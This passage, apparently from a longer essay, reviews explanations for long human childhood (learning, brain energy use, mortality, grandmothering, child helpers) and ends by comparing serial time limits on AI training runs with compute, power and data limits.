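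The result is what embodied capital theory predicts, but "skill" in this model means everything that improves with age, including height and strength. A child may be bad at digging tubers because they aren't strong enough to break hard ground. Most of the original studies also covered only one type of food, so differences between foods could partly reflect differences between societies or research methods. A slow rise in returns also fits equally well with childhood being long for some other reason and children learning gradually during it.

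### When hunting skill peaks

In 2020, Jeremy Koster and colleagues assembled a much larger set of hunting records, about 23,000 from more than 1,800 people in 40 places. As Hagen summarizes it, skill peaked in the early 30s and stayed fairly flat through adulthood. The peak is earlier and the curve flatter than in the original embodied capital theory's curve for men, and Hagen thinks the theory may need modifying. The records provide little evidence about childhood, because only 7% of the observations came from people under 20 and 0.2% from children under ten.

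Studies of single societies separate skill from strength more clearly. Lew-Levy and Boyette report that Ache men are strongest at about 25 but hunt best in their mid-thirties. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* describes a similar gap among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who farm as well as forage. Tsimane hunters found the most signs of game, such as tracks, in their mid-twenties, but their kill rate peaked at 39. Hunters evidently keep learning for years after their strength peaks.

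But most of this learning happens after people have become able to reproduce, so it cannot be what delays reproductive maturity. In the model it belongs to $g$, which lengthens childhood only by making a long life more valuable. The gap between the two ages is smaller if measured from when men actually start families. Half of !Kung girls married before their first menstruation, to husbands who were ten years older on average, so a man might be close to 30 when his first child was born. Marriage customs cause that delay, though, and men are physically mature long before then.

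### Practice, strength and knowledge

The most direct test is to compare children of the same age who have had different amounts of practice. Nicholas Blurton Jones and Frank Marlowe did this among the Hadza in 2002, with a contest in skills such as digging tubers and archery. Some of the young people had spent years in boarding school, away from foraging, and should have done worse if childhood is long because these skills take many years to learn. Pretelli and colleagues report that time at school did not reduce their collection rates, and Lew-Levy and Boyette report that more experience did not necessarily improve digging or archery. Blurton Jones and Marlowe concluded that the need to learn does not fully explain the long period before reproduction.

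This is stronger evidence than a rise in returns with age, because comparing people with different amounts of practice keeps age and growth from being mistaken for learning. But no one assigned children to boarding school at random, so those who went may have differed in other ways. A contest also leaves out the parts of foraging that depend most on knowledge, such as working out where an animal has gone. The result is good evidence that digging and shooting do not need a whole childhood of practice, but weaker evidence about tracking.

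John Bock found clearer effects of practice among part-time foragers in Botswana. At tasks such as cracking nuts and pounding grain, older children did better than younger ones with the same experience, and children with more experience did better than others of the same age, so growth and practice both helped. Among the Mardu of Australia, children's success at hunting goanna lizards depended largely on their walking speed, which increases with height, but the researchers did not measure the children's knowledge.

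In *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* (2023), Pretelli, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues measured knowledge, height and grip strength separately. Children on Pemba, an island off the Tanzanian coast, forage part-time. The researchers tested 93 people's knowledge of local plants and animals with 50 questions, 27 pictures and a request to list every creature they could think of. They then recorded what 63 people caught or collected on 370 trips.

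Ten-year-olds collecting shellfish got about 80% of the maximum return, but ten-year-old boys setting snares had only about 30% of the maximum success rate. This matches the pattern across the 28 societies. The individual measurements did not show that knowledge was the reason:

- Taller people collected more shellfish, probably because longer strides cover more ground.
- People with a stronger grip collected slightly less shellfish.
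- People who knew more did no better at either activity, and if anything slightly worse.

The snare data were too limited to show much, because only 31 of 724 traps caught anything. The knowledge test also covered topics irrelevant to these tasks, such as medicinal plants and deep-sea fish.

A more interesting explanation is that foragers on Pemba share what they know. Boys discuss together where to place their traps. The best predictors of a shellfish haul were the length of the trip and how far the tide had gone out, and only one person in a group needs to know when the tide will be lowest. Knowledge could then help the whole group without the members who know more bringing back more than the others. Sharing would also weaken the case that childhood is long because of learning, since a young adult could rely on a more knowledgeable companion instead of spending extra years learning. The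 researchers describe their findings as only weak support for embodied capital theory, and note that foods such as big game may demand more individual skill.

### Childhood as protected exploration

All of these studies treat learning as practice for adult work. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, proposes that childhood is for exploring instead. An explore–exploit choice is between trying something new, which brings information, and repeating what already works, as when someone picks between a new restaurant and a familiar one. Exploring is most useful early, when a learner knows little and has plenty of time to use what they find out. In Gopnik's account, adults provide food and safety so that children can explore without having to succeed at anything yet.

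Gopnik compares this with simulated annealing, a computer method for searching through many possible solutions. The program starts with large, partly random jumps and gradually moves to small improvements. If it made only small improvements from the start, it could get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but much worse than a very different one. On this view, children's distractibility and poor planning are partly useful because they keep the search broad.

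Gopnik's laboratory tested this with a box that lights up when someone puts certain blocks on it. Preschoolers and adults watched examples showing either that single blocks made it work or that it needed a combination. After seeing an ambiguous pattern, they had to operate the box with new blocks. Both groups initially expected single blocks to work, and they did equally well when that was true. When the box needed a combination, the children did substantially better. The team found the same result with low-income children and adults in Peru and low-income preschoolers in the United States.

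In another game, some blocks brought rewards and others brought losses. The rule depended on two features. For example, black striped blocks brought losses but black spotted ones did not. After one loss, adults tended to avoid every block that shared an obvious feature with the bad one, so they never saw the evidence that would have corrected them. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks, lost some rewards along the way, and learned the rule.

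Other young animals also explore more than adults. Young spotted hyenas try a wider variety of actions on a puzzle box. Young rats prefer to approach a cue that predicts a shock rather than one that predicts nothing, especially when their mother is present. Cabbage white butterflies that rely more on learning develop more slowly and have fewer offspring.

These experiments show that children learn differently more clearly than they explain why childhood lasts so long. Adults still do better on most laboratory tasks, as Gopnik acknowledges, and the tasks where children do better were designed to reward a broad search. Size and strength played no part in the box experiment, so the difference there was purely mental. But the ages at which children do better only partly fit the idea that childhood is long because it allows exploration. In a similar task about why people behave as they do, preschoolers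 followed the evidence, while six-year-olds already explained behavior by personality, as adults tend to. Adolescents were flexible again about people, but not about machines. If exploration were the main reason for a long childhood, we would expect the advantage to last through the slow-growing years from five to ten.

Play gives children a way to use those middle years. In Botswana, girls pretended to pound grain until about age eight, when they began doing it for real, and boys played target games until about twelve. Lew-Levy and Boyette observed 50 children of Aka foragers and 48 of Ngandu farmers in the Central African Republic. The children did simple tasks for real more often than in play, and play that imitated work declined with age. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they did not play at complex tasks more often than they did them for real. Children thus seem to play mainly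 at tasks they cannot yet do well. Such play would be useful practice in a childhood that was long for any reason, so it does not show that natural selection lengthened childhood to allow for it.

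## Rival explanations of long childhood

Children can learn a great deal during a long childhood even if the need to learn isn't what made it long. Lew-Levy and colleagues describe two other possible causes: long childhoods may be a by-product of long lives, or slow-growing children may offset some of the burden of raising them by helping their mothers. A child's brain may also use so much energy that the body cannot grow faster. If any of these is the main cause, childhood would last about as long even if children had much less to learn.

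### The energy a young brain uses

A child's food has to run the brain and the rest of the body, fight infections, and fuel movement and growth. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) tested an old idea that the brain uses so much of a child's energy that the body has to grow slowly. They combined existing PET scans, which show how fast the brain takes up glucose (its main fuel), with MRI scans, which show its volume. The glucose figures came from 36 people and the volumes from 402, according to the Kazakh news agency Kazinform. They then compared the brain's glucose use at each age with the energy the whole body uses at rest and in a full day.

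| Brain's glucose use as a share of | Boys at birth | Boys at childhood peak | Girls at birth | Girls at childhood peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the body's resting energy | 52.5% | 66.3% | 59.8% | 65.0% |
| the body's daily energy needs | 35.4% | 43.3% | 38.7% | 43.8% |

According to Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014), the brain's share of the body's energy use peaks at about age four, and its total glucose use peaks at five, at twice the adult level. Researchers had expected the share to be highest at birth, when the brain is largest relative to the body. Weight gain starts to slow at around six months, according to Science News' *A hungry brain slurps up a kid's energy*. It is slowest at about the age when the brain's share peaks, then speeds up as that share falls, until puberty.

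Under the energy explanation, the supply of energy would limit how fast children grow. A four-year-old who already had every adult skill would still have to feed the same brain, and a child with more food could grow faster without learning any faster. The explanation therefore predicts that well-fed children will grow up sooner, even if they have just as much to learn. Mateos, Zorrilla-Revilla and Rodríguez (2022), in *Let's Play at Digging*, note that children in industrialized countries do grow faster, and that better living conditions go with an earlier adolescent growth spurt. Food may not be the only reason. Hackman (2024) lists sensitivity to infection, along with the brain, among the demands on a child's energy, and children in rich countries have fewer infections to fight.

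The match between the brain's energy use and slow growth does not prove that one causes the other. The brain's share of energy depends on how much the whole body uses, so it would also be large in a child who stayed small for some other reason. The brain's total glucose use, which peaks at age five, does not have this problem, but that finding comes from few scans.

Slow growth also saves little energy directly. Forager children gain about 2.1 kilograms a year between five and ten. Even at a generous 5 kilocalories per gram of new tissue, this takes about 29 kilocalories a day, or 2% of the roughly 1,300 that a five-year-old uses. Doubling the growth rate would add only 2% more. Most of the saving must come from having a smaller body and from moving less, which Kuzawa's team says children of this age do.

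Researchers also disagree to some extent about what the brain does with the glucose. *Aerobic glycolysis in the primate brain* proposes that some of it helps to build tissue, so high uptake on a scan may not mean high activity. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* (2018) found no support for the idea that children's brains use unusually large amounts of glucose without burning it with oxygen, which favors the original reading.

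Kuzawa treats energy and learning as connected explanations. In Simon's *Inside the very hungry brains of preschoolers*, Kuzawa attributes the peak in the brain's energy use to the extra synapses (connections between brain cells) that children maintain in order to learn quickly. Brain growth can't explain the peak because the brain is nearly full-sized by then. The timing fits only roughly, since the 2018 paper puts peak synapse density at two to three years. If Kuzawa is right, learning raises the brain's energy use, which slows growth, but the number of years that learning takes still doesn't determine how long childhood lasts.

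The energy limit also eases well before childhood ends. The brain's share of the body's energy use falls after about age four, but forager women first give birth at nearly 20.

### Long lives and late maturity

Eric Charnov's model of mammal life histories leaves out learning. Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones explain in *Human Life Histories* that, in this model, a young animal puts its spare energy into growth after weaning, then switches it to producing offspring at maturity. A larger mother has more energy to spend, so, as in the embodied capital model, a female benefits from delaying maturity until another year of growth would add less to her output than her yearly risk of death would take away.

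Suppose another year of growth would raise an animal's output by 4%. Chimpanzees that reach adulthood live about 17.9 more years on average, a yearly death rate of 5.6%. Waiting a year multiplies a chimpanzee's expected output by $1.04 \times e^{-0.056}$, or about 0.98, so it should mature now. Human foragers live about 32.9 more years after reaching adulthood, a death rate of 3.0%. Waiting multiplies their expected output by $1.04 \times e^{-0.030}$, or about 1.01, so they should wait.

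The gain from another year shrinks as an animal gets bigger. In the growth equation from the previous section, weight $w$ increases at a rate of $A\,w^{0.75}$ a year, and an adult's output is proportional to the same quantity. Another year of growth therefore raises output by a fraction $0.75A/w^{0.25}$, and the animal should stop growing when this falls to the death rate, $M$. Solving the growth equation for the time this takes gives

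$$\alpha M = 3\left(1-\delta^{1/4}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of years from weaning to maturity and $\delta$ is weaning weight as a fraction of adult weight. This fraction is roughly constant across mammals, so $\alpha$ should be a fixed fraction of average adult lifespan, which is $1/M$.

| | Average adult lifespan (years) | Weaning to maturity (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orangutans | 17.9 | 8.3 | 0.46 |
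| Gorillas | 13.9 | 6.3 | 0.45 |
| Chimpanzees | 17.9 | 8.2 | 0.46 |
| Humans | 32.9 | 14.5 | 0.44 |

The best evidence for the mortality explanation is that humans mature at about the age their lifespans predict. At the chimpanzee ratio, they should take 15.1 years from weaning to maturity, and they take 14.5. If children needed extra years for learning, beyond those that any ape with such a long life would spend growing, humans should mature later than predicted. Hawkes and colleagues cite a wider comparison of 16 primate species in which humans also fall within the normal range.

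The growth rate $A$ cancels out of the formula, which is a problem for the energy explanation. In this model, a species that grows slowly ends up smaller but does not mature later. Primates fit this pattern, since they grow less than half as fast as other mammals of their size and are smaller at a given age of maturity. A brain that uses a lot of energy would then produce small adults rather than long childhoods, unless humans had another reason to reach a certain size, such as the difficulty of giving birth or digging tubers with a ten-year-old's body.

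The model predicts ratios better than actual values. If animals wean at a third of adult weight, the formula gives a ratio of 0.72, well above the roughly 0.45 seen in apes. Humans and chimpanzees both have a growth rate of roughly 0.2. At that rate, the model predicts that chimpanzees stop growing at about 52 kilograms, which is not far off, but that humans stop at about 590 kilograms. Charnov later replaced the simple growth equation with a more realistic S-shaped curve, and Hawkes (2003), in *Grandmothers and the Evolution of Human Longevity*, judges that the basic results still hold.

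Some biologists have argued that the model can't have a best age of maturity, because delaying maturity both raises the risk of early death and reduces births per year. Hawkes and colleagues reply that natural selection sets the age of maturity for a given weaning weight and, separately, the weaning weight for a given adult weight.

The close human fit also depends on counting from weaning. Charnov's model assumes that young animals fuel their own growth after weaning, but human children do not. Measured from birth, using the weaning ages in the previous section, maturation takes about 0.74 of an average adult lifespan in chimpanzees and about 0.52 in humans, so humans would mature early for their lifespan. That still gives no sign of extra years for learning, but the match is less exact than it appears in the table.

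A harder objection is that long life and long childhood would also go together if learning had caused both, as embodied capital theory predicts. The ratio shows that the two evolved together, but not what started the change. *Reading hominin life history in fossil bones and teeth*, a 2026 review, attributes longer human lives to lower unavoidable mortality, as our ancestors became top predators instead of possible prey and shared food in hard times. But according to the review, slower development does not inevitably follow from living longer.

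### Grandmothers

Something must have lowered adult death rates for the mortality explanation to work. Hawkes, O'Connell and colleagues (1998), in *Grandmothering, menopause, and the evolution of human life histories*, proposed that it was help from older women. The argument runs as follows:

1. As Africa became drier, soft fruits grew scarcer and plants with deep underground tubers spread. Adults could dig up the tubers, but young children could not.
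2. Mothers could live in such places only by feeding their children after weaning.
3. Older women who were no longer having babies could take over some of this feeding, so their daughters could wean sooner and have the next child earlier.
4. Women who stayed vigorous for longer left more grandchildren, so natural selection favored slower aging.
5. With lower adult death rates, it paid to grow for longer before maturing, as in Charnov's model.

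The hypothesis explains menopause without supposing that humans evolved to stop having children early. It holds instead that the rest of the body came to last longer than the ovaries. Chimpanzees also have few or no births after their early forties, but only about 17% of females who reach maturity live past that age, compared with 59% to 79% in four forager groups.

The grandmother hypothesis also predicts that human mothers should have babies faster than is normal for an ape that matures so late. Species that mature later generally have fewer offspring a year, but human foragers have about 0.142 daughters a year during their childbearing years, compared with 0.087 for chimpanzees. Hawkes and colleagues calculate that the human rate is more than twice what they would expect without grandmothers. The learning explanation does not specifically predict fast births, although surplus meat from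 fathers could also have made them possible.

The most direct evidence comes from the Hadza. A child's weight gain depended on how much its mother foraged, except after she had a new baby, when it depended on how much the grandmother foraged. Hawkes acknowledges in *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* (2023) that the first sample was small. Researchers have found similar effects in some other populations but not among the Ache. According to Hagen, Tsimane grandfathers provide more calories to grandchildren than grandmothers do.

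Some researchers have also doubted that many people reached old age before modern medicine. Hawkes and Blurton Jones, in *Human Age Structures, Paleodemography, and the Grandmother Hypothesis*, trace much of this doubt to misreading life expectancy at birth, which infant deaths pull down. In France in 1850, life expectancy at birth was 39, but 72% of women who reached maturity lived past 45, and those who reached 45 lived another 24 years on average. Ancient skeletal samples also undercount old people, because their bones preserve badly and the usual methods underestimate adults' ages at death.

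Simulations partly support the hypothesis. Hagen modeled forager families in which mothers had a child every three or four years and stopped at 30, 38, 50 or 60. Parents in midlife could not produce enough food for their families. They could avoid the shortage if mothers stopped having babies in midlife, older children produced more of their own food, and older parents sent help. Grandparents are therefore useful in the model, but Hagen assumed that every child left home at 20 to start a family, so the result does not explain why people take 20 years to do so.

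Aimé, André and Raymond (2017), in *Grandmothering and cognitive resources are required for the emergence of menopause*, simulated the evolution of people whose small artificial neural networks decided how to divide their resources. A long life after menopause emerged only when grandmothering and cognitive resources were both present. If real evolution worked this way, grandmothering could not have lengthened human lives without the mental abilities that the mortality explanation leaves out.

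### Children as helpers

A slow-growing child eats less than an adult and can do useful work. By looking after a baby, fetching water or gathering fruit, the child frees its mother to find food and have another baby sooner. Natural selection can favor this because a full sibling shares, on average, as many of a child's genes as its own offspring would. A year of helping that leads to one extra surviving full sibling is therefore worth as much genetically as having one child.

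If this explanation is right, children should contribute early, mostly at easy tasks that suit their size, and their work should raise their mothers' birth rate. If childhood were mainly a long apprenticeship, we would expect children to spend much of it practicing difficult skills, which would burden their parents.

Lew-Levy and colleagues measured how 690 children aged about 3 to 18 spent their days in 12 foraging and mixed-subsistence societies. Children aged about 7 to 12 spent 11% of their time producing food and 12% on household work, while adolescents spent 21% and 19%. Earlier work among the San of southern Africa found that mothers and children together got more food per hour when the children processed food in camp than when they went along to gather it. According to Mateos and colleagues, !Kung and Hadza children can collect between half and all of the energy they need each day,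 depending on their age, their sex and the food.

Lew-Levy and Boyette report that children in Maya farming families in Mexico produced more than they consumed for several years before starting families of their own, so lack of skill evidently did not delay their reproduction. But growing maize takes less skill and strength than most foraging, and it is too recent to have shaped the length of human childhood.

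Other results fit less well. Lew-Levy's team expected children in harsher environments to do more childcare and household work, leaving adults free to find food. Rainfall, temperature and plant growth made little difference. Where dangerous animals or dehydration posed greater risks, children did less of this work and about the same amount of food production. The researchers suggest that families adjust children's activities so that they learn early how to cooperate safely with adults, which would make the work partly a form of learning.

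Children's help also can't fully offset what it takes to raise them, since most forager children eat more than they produce until their mid- to late teens. Supporters can reply that help only has to reduce the burden of each child enough for a mother to raise several dependent children at once, as in Hagen's simulations. But this better explains how mothers can support slow-growing children than why the children grow slowly. Lew-Levy and colleagues describe the idea as children making the best of growing slowly, which takes the slow growth as given.

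*The Homo erectus Female Revisited* (2025) used modern measurements to recalculate how much energy a mother of this extinct human ancestor would have needed. An influential earlier paper had underestimated her daily energy use and overestimated the energy needed for pregnancy and nursing. The errors roughly cancelled, so the recalculation still found that having babies at the human pace would have taken much less energy per child. This fits the idea that needing less energy per child mattered. Someone then had to help feed the children she weaned early, but the calculation doesn't show whether grandmothers, fathers or older siblings did.

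### Combining the explanations

These explanations can all be partly true, because they affect the same decision about when to mature. Suppose, as an invented example, that at some age another year of growth would raise a person's adult output by 2% and another year of learning would raise it by a further 2%. Waiting a year to mature would not be worthwhile at the chimpanzee death rate of 5.6%, but it would be at the human rate of 3.0%. The gain from growth or learning alone would be too small even at the human rate, so longer lives and learning would both be needed to explain the delay. Help given to a mother would further reduce the disadvantage of waiting.

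If growth alone added 3.5%, extending childhood by a year would be worthwhile at the human death rate whether or not there was anything to learn. Longer lives would already have made that year available, and children would be using it to learn. Removing the need to learn would not shorten childhood, although people would still benefit from learning during it.

The evidence leans towards the view that children use the time a long childhood gives them to learn, rather than that childhood is long because learning requires it, at least for most of childhood. Humans mature no later than expected for a primate with their adult lifespan, and Hadza youths who had spent years at boarding school did about as well at digging and archery as those who had not. Learning could still have played a smaller role, or started the lengthening of childhood without determining how long it became. Kuzawa suggests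 that as humans evolved more demanding forms of learning, growth slowed and maturity came later, which left more time to learn. *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* likewise concludes that it is more likely that large brains, food sharing and faster births evolved together than that one came first.

Food also acts on a shorter timescale than the other influences. A better-fed child can grow faster within a few years, while a fall in adult death rates changes the age of maturity only through natural selection over many generations. The earlier growth spurts of well-fed children today are therefore good evidence that energy limits how fast a child can grow, but weak evidence about whether mortality or learning shaped the long growth schedule those children inherited.

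## Does learning time limit the useful size of brains and models?

Humans are one species, so their long childhood alone can't show whether larger brains generally need more time. If the three-premise argument holds for brains, species with larger brains should mature later because learning takes them longer.

### Brain size and maturity in primates

Primates with larger brains mature later. Street, Navarrete and colleagues (2017), in *Coevolution of cultural intelligence, extended life history, sociality, and brain size*, compared many species and concluded that large brains had evolved together with long lives, group living and social learning (learning from other animals). They later found an error in their body-mass data and repeated the analysis for their *Correction* (2019). After allowing for body size, species with larger brains no longer clearly lived longer, formed larger groups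 or learned more from one another, but they still had longer juvenile periods.

| Link with brain volume | Species | Coefficient | Estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile period | 98 | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| Lifespan | 112 | 0.06 | 17.3% |
| Group size | 151 | 0.03 | 9.5% |

The juvenile-period coefficient hardly changed when the great apes were left out, so the result does not depend on a few very slow-growing species. If the variables are log-transformed, as is usual in such work, a species with twice the juvenile period has a brain about 13% larger for its body size.

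The corrected data fit the learning explanation less well. After adjusting for body size and for how much each species had been studied, researchers had reported social learning more often in long-lived species but less often in species with long juvenile periods. If animals stayed young in order to learn from their elders, species with long juvenile periods should show more social learning. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) simulates the evolution of brains and culture. In its model, larger brains go with longer juvenile periods only in species that rely heavily on social learning. Most primates may not rely on it enough to show this pattern.

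Two other possible explanations for the link between long development and large brains do not require learning to be slow. One is that slow growth leads to large brains. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* describes work by Barbara Finlay and colleagues, who found that the length of development predicts final brain size in mammals from mice to humans. An animal that matures slowly because its death rate is low would then have a larger brain because it has longer to grow one. *Why big brains?* (2021) suggests the other explanation for primates and carnivores, in which a long development helps to offset the costs of producing and running the brain.

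The pattern does not always hold outside mammals. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) reports no consistent link between brain size and age at sexual maturity in octopuses, squid and their relatives.

### Skills that come in order

The first premise, that some learning has to happen in sequence, has better support. Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2020), in *When ontogeny recapitulates phylogeny*, spent more than seven years watching 128 captive primates of 36 species handle food. They sorted the animals' actions into eight levels, from grasping an object with one hand to using several objects at once. In all but one species, a gibbon, the skills appeared in the same order, so the harder ones probably depend on the easier ones.

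Larger-brained species reached their adult skill level later. Heldstab and colleagues attribute this to a later start, because brain size was unrelated to the pace at which a species moved from one level to the next. But they measured pace on a logarithmic scale of age. If a small-brained species shows its first skill at 50 days and its last at 200, a larger-brained species that starts at 100 days and keeps the same logarithmic pace finishes at 400, so it takes 300 days to go through the sequence instead of 150. A larger brain therefore probably does need more days to go through the sequence.

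That is the best evidence for the second premise in brains, but it concerns infancy. In 94% of the species, the young could handle food as adults do by about the time they were weaned, so the sequence could lengthen infancy but would have little effect on the years between weaning and first reproduction. Schuppli's orangutans fit the same pattern, as they were also skilled well before they first gave birth. Captive animals also face fewer foraging problems than wild ones, so the most difficult skills may be missing.

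### A model in which the brain stores skills

Comparisons between species can't separate the time a brain takes to grow from the time it takes to learn. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) puts both into one mathematical model. In the model, a female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Part of the brain's energy goes to learning and remembering skills, and better skills bring in more food. Natural selection favors the best division of energy at each age.

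The researchers took the energy costs of brain tissue from Kuzawa's data and tried different mixtures of four challenges: getting food alone, getting it with a partner, competing with another individual, and competing as a pair against another pair. The mixture that best reproduced an adult woman's brain and body size was 60% solitary, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between pairs. Cooperation made brains smaller, because a partner's skill could replace one's own.

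The simulated females also had a childhood, an adolescence and an adulthood at about the right ages. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers adjusted several of the model's 26 parameters, including the cost of learning and the amount of maternal care, until the simulated growth curves roughly matched real ones (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025, *Why did the human brain size evolve?*).

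The model's rule for learning bears directly on the second premise. Once the brain has stopped growing, the rule amounts to

$$E_k\frac{dx_k}{dt} = s_k B_b x_b - B_k x_k.$$

Here $x_k$ is the amount of skill and $x_b$ is the mass of the brain. Each kilogram of brain uses energy at a rate $B_b$, of which a share $s_k$ goes to skills. Learning a unit of skill takes energy $E_k$, and remembering it takes $B_k$ a year. Skill rises until remembering it uses all the available energy, at

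$$x_k = \frac{s_k B_b}{B_k}\,x_b.$$

Doubling the brain doubles this ceiling, but the gap to the ceiling closes at a rate $B_k/E_k$, which does not depend on brain size. A brain twice as large therefore learns twice as much a year and takes the same time to approach its ceiling. In this model, the second premise fails for learning itself. González-Forero and Gardner put the adult ceiling at about 3.9 terabytes.

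A larger brain does take longer to grow. The 2025 paper gives the ages at which brains reach adult size in the model, and the table sets them beside the adult female brain masses to which González-Forero and Gardner fitted it:

| Species | Adult female brain | Age at adult brain size in the model |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo habilis* | 0.60 kg | 2–3 years |
| *Homo ergaster* | 0.85 kg | 3–4 years |
| *Homo erectus* | 0.98 kg | 7–8 years |
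| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1.16 kg | about 11 years |
| *Homo sapiens* | 1.31 kg | over 12 years |
| Neanderthals | 1.44 kg | over 12 years |

Recent brain scans of living people suggest that total brain volume peaks at about age 12, though older studies estimated that the brain reaches 90% to 100% of adult size at five to seven. Chimpanzee brains reach adult size between ages two and five.

The equation treats skill as a single quantity, with no skill depending on another, so it cannot represent the fixed order that Heldstab's team observed. In a model with prerequisites, larger brains might well need more years. In the current model, the return on skill limits brain size, and human-sized brains evolve only if young people keep getting noticeably better at finding food as they learn more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that this continued improvement may depend on having a large stock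 of culture to learn from.

### Teeth from Dmanisi

Fossils can show which came first, slow growth or large brains. Teeth record growth in microscopic daily layers, much as trees do in yearly rings. Christoph Zollikofer's team used X-ray imaging to read these layers in a young member of an early *Homo* species, who lived about 1.77 million years ago at Dmanisi in Georgia. The species had brains only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's.

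According to *Dental evidence for extended growth in early Homo from Dmanisi* (2024), the Dmanisi individual died at about 11.4 years, shortly before its teeth finished developing. Its teeth grew about as fast as a great ape's, but the back teeth lagged behind the front ones, as they do in human children, and then caught up in a late spurt. The team concludes that early *Homo* evolved a longer growth phase before the rest of its life history slowed down, and that brain growth may not have been the reason. In ESRF's *The secrets of fossil teeth revealed by the synchrotron* (2024), an account from the laboratory that scanned the fossil, the researchers suggest that children stayed dependent for longer as older people had more to teach them. Larger brains would have evolved later, partly to hold more of what was taught.

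If that is right, the need to learn lengthened childhood while brains were still small, which supports the learning explanation of childhood but not the idea that brain size sets the time required. But outside experts doubt that premise. Science News' *Fossil teeth hint at a surprisingly early start to humans’ long childhoods* reports that the Dmanisi youth would have reached dental maturity between 12 and 13.5, compared with 11 to 13 in chimpanzees and 18 to 22 in people today. Tanya Smith, a paleoanthropologist, points out that its first molar came through at about three and a half, closer to the chimpanzee age, and that this tooth is a good guide to the rest of development. Kevin Kuykendall, another paleoanthropologist, thinks diet or the age of weaning could explain the slow start.

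Smith's objection seems strong, because every theory predicts that an animal with a nearly ape-sized brain would have nearly ape-like dental maturity, and one individual can't establish much about a species.

Later fossils fit a link with brain size somewhat better. *Short and long period growth markers of enamel formation* (2020) notes that australopiths and early *Homo* developed their teeth faster than modern humans, and finds some features closer to ours in Spanish fossils from about 1.2 to 0.4 million years ago, when brains were getting larger. But Neanderthal brains were at least as large as ours, and Gopnik cites evidence that *Homo sapiens* had a longer period of immaturity, so brain size alone evidently doesn't determine the length of childhood.

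### How late maturity caps brain size

The third premise, a cap on the time available, has good support in primates. *Slowly but Surely* (Song and van Schaik, 2025) summarizes earlier comparisons of species by relative brain size (brain size after allowing for body size). A species one standard deviation higher in relative brain size first reproduces 0.6 standard deviations later and has a birth rate 0.5 standard deviations lower, but its maximum lifespan is only 0.2 standard deviations longer.

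Suppose a female has 20 years to reproduce and bears 0.1 daughters a year. She has two daughters, and half of them must survive to adulthood to keep the population steady. If a larger brain cuts her birth rate to 0.08 and lengthens her daughters' youth, she has 1.6 daughters, and 62.5% of them must survive that longer youth. Populations of the largest-brained primates could barely grow even if none of the animals died.

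Song and van Schaik found that better survival of the young offsets part of this. Across 18 wild primate species, those with larger relative brains had a higher share of their young survive to the age of first reproduction, and the effect was already visible in the first year of life. They credit parents, who feed and protect their young for longer. Slow-living mothers might also keep their young alive simply by staying alive themselves, regardless of brain size.

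On this evidence, the limit on brain size depends on how well adults can keep slow-growing young alive and how soon they can have more. Humans raised this limit by feeding weaned children, which let mothers have the next baby sooner but did not make children learn faster.

### Which limit reaches models first

For models the premises are easier to check, because developers know how many steps a run takes. The first holds, since gradient steps run in order. The second holds as long as useful batches grow more slowly than the training data. The third holds because developers stop after months. But the argument says only that a limit exists, and other limits may stop a developer sooner. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of them would allow by 2030, with runs of two to nine months:

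| Limit | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | $10^{28}$ to $3\times10^{29}$ |
| Electricity across several sites | $2\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{30}$ |
| Chip production | $10^{29}$ to $5\times10^{30}$ |
| Training data | $6\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{32}$ |
| Latency | $3\times10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

Taking the limits together, Epoch AI expected training runs of about $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP to be feasible. It expected electricity to be the first limit reached and chips the second, and called the latency wall "a distant constraint". Data was the most uncertain limit, partly because nobody knew how much images, video and machine-written text would help.

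Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculation gives a serial floor for such a run. Under their assumptions, the floor grows as the square root of training compute and reaches three months at $2\times10^{31}$ FLOP. A run of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP uses a hundredth of that compute, so its floor is a tenth as long, or about nine days. The largest run whose size Epoch AI lists as known, xAI's Grok 4, used about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, which gives a floor of about 11 hours.

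Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) projects that the largest models of 2030 will need about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. If Grok 4 is the 2025 baseline, that means about $5\times10^{29}$ FLOP, still well below the latency wall.

The electricity available to AI developers has grown quickly. The 2024 forecast estimated that a $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP run would need about 6 gigawatts, assuming more efficient chips and longer runs. Epoch AI reports outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. That capacity covers everything each company does, and present chips do less computation with the same power than the 2024 forecast assumed. Four gigawatts would run about 2.4 million of Nvidia's H100s, which could do at most about $2\times10^{28}$ FLOP in three months. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected chips to start idling at about this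 size because they can't move data fast enough. A developer could soon face that problem, which more money can overcome, while the latency limit applies to runs a thousand times larger.

According to Epoch AI, large clusters typically take one to two years to build and very large data centers take one to three, though xAI finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. Longer building times would slow the growth of compute and postpone the wall.

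### A training run as long as a childhood

The most compute that latency allows in a training run grows with the square of the run's length, so an 18-year run could use $72^2$, or about 5,200, times as much as a three-month run. The total would be roughly $10^{35}$ FLOP. The model would have about 30 quadrillion parameters and read about 600 quadrillion tokens, some 30 times Epoch AI's highest estimate of the data available by 2030. Finishing in 18 years would take about 180 billion H100s running at full speed. Including cooling and supporting equipment, they would draw about 650 times the average US power generation in 2023.

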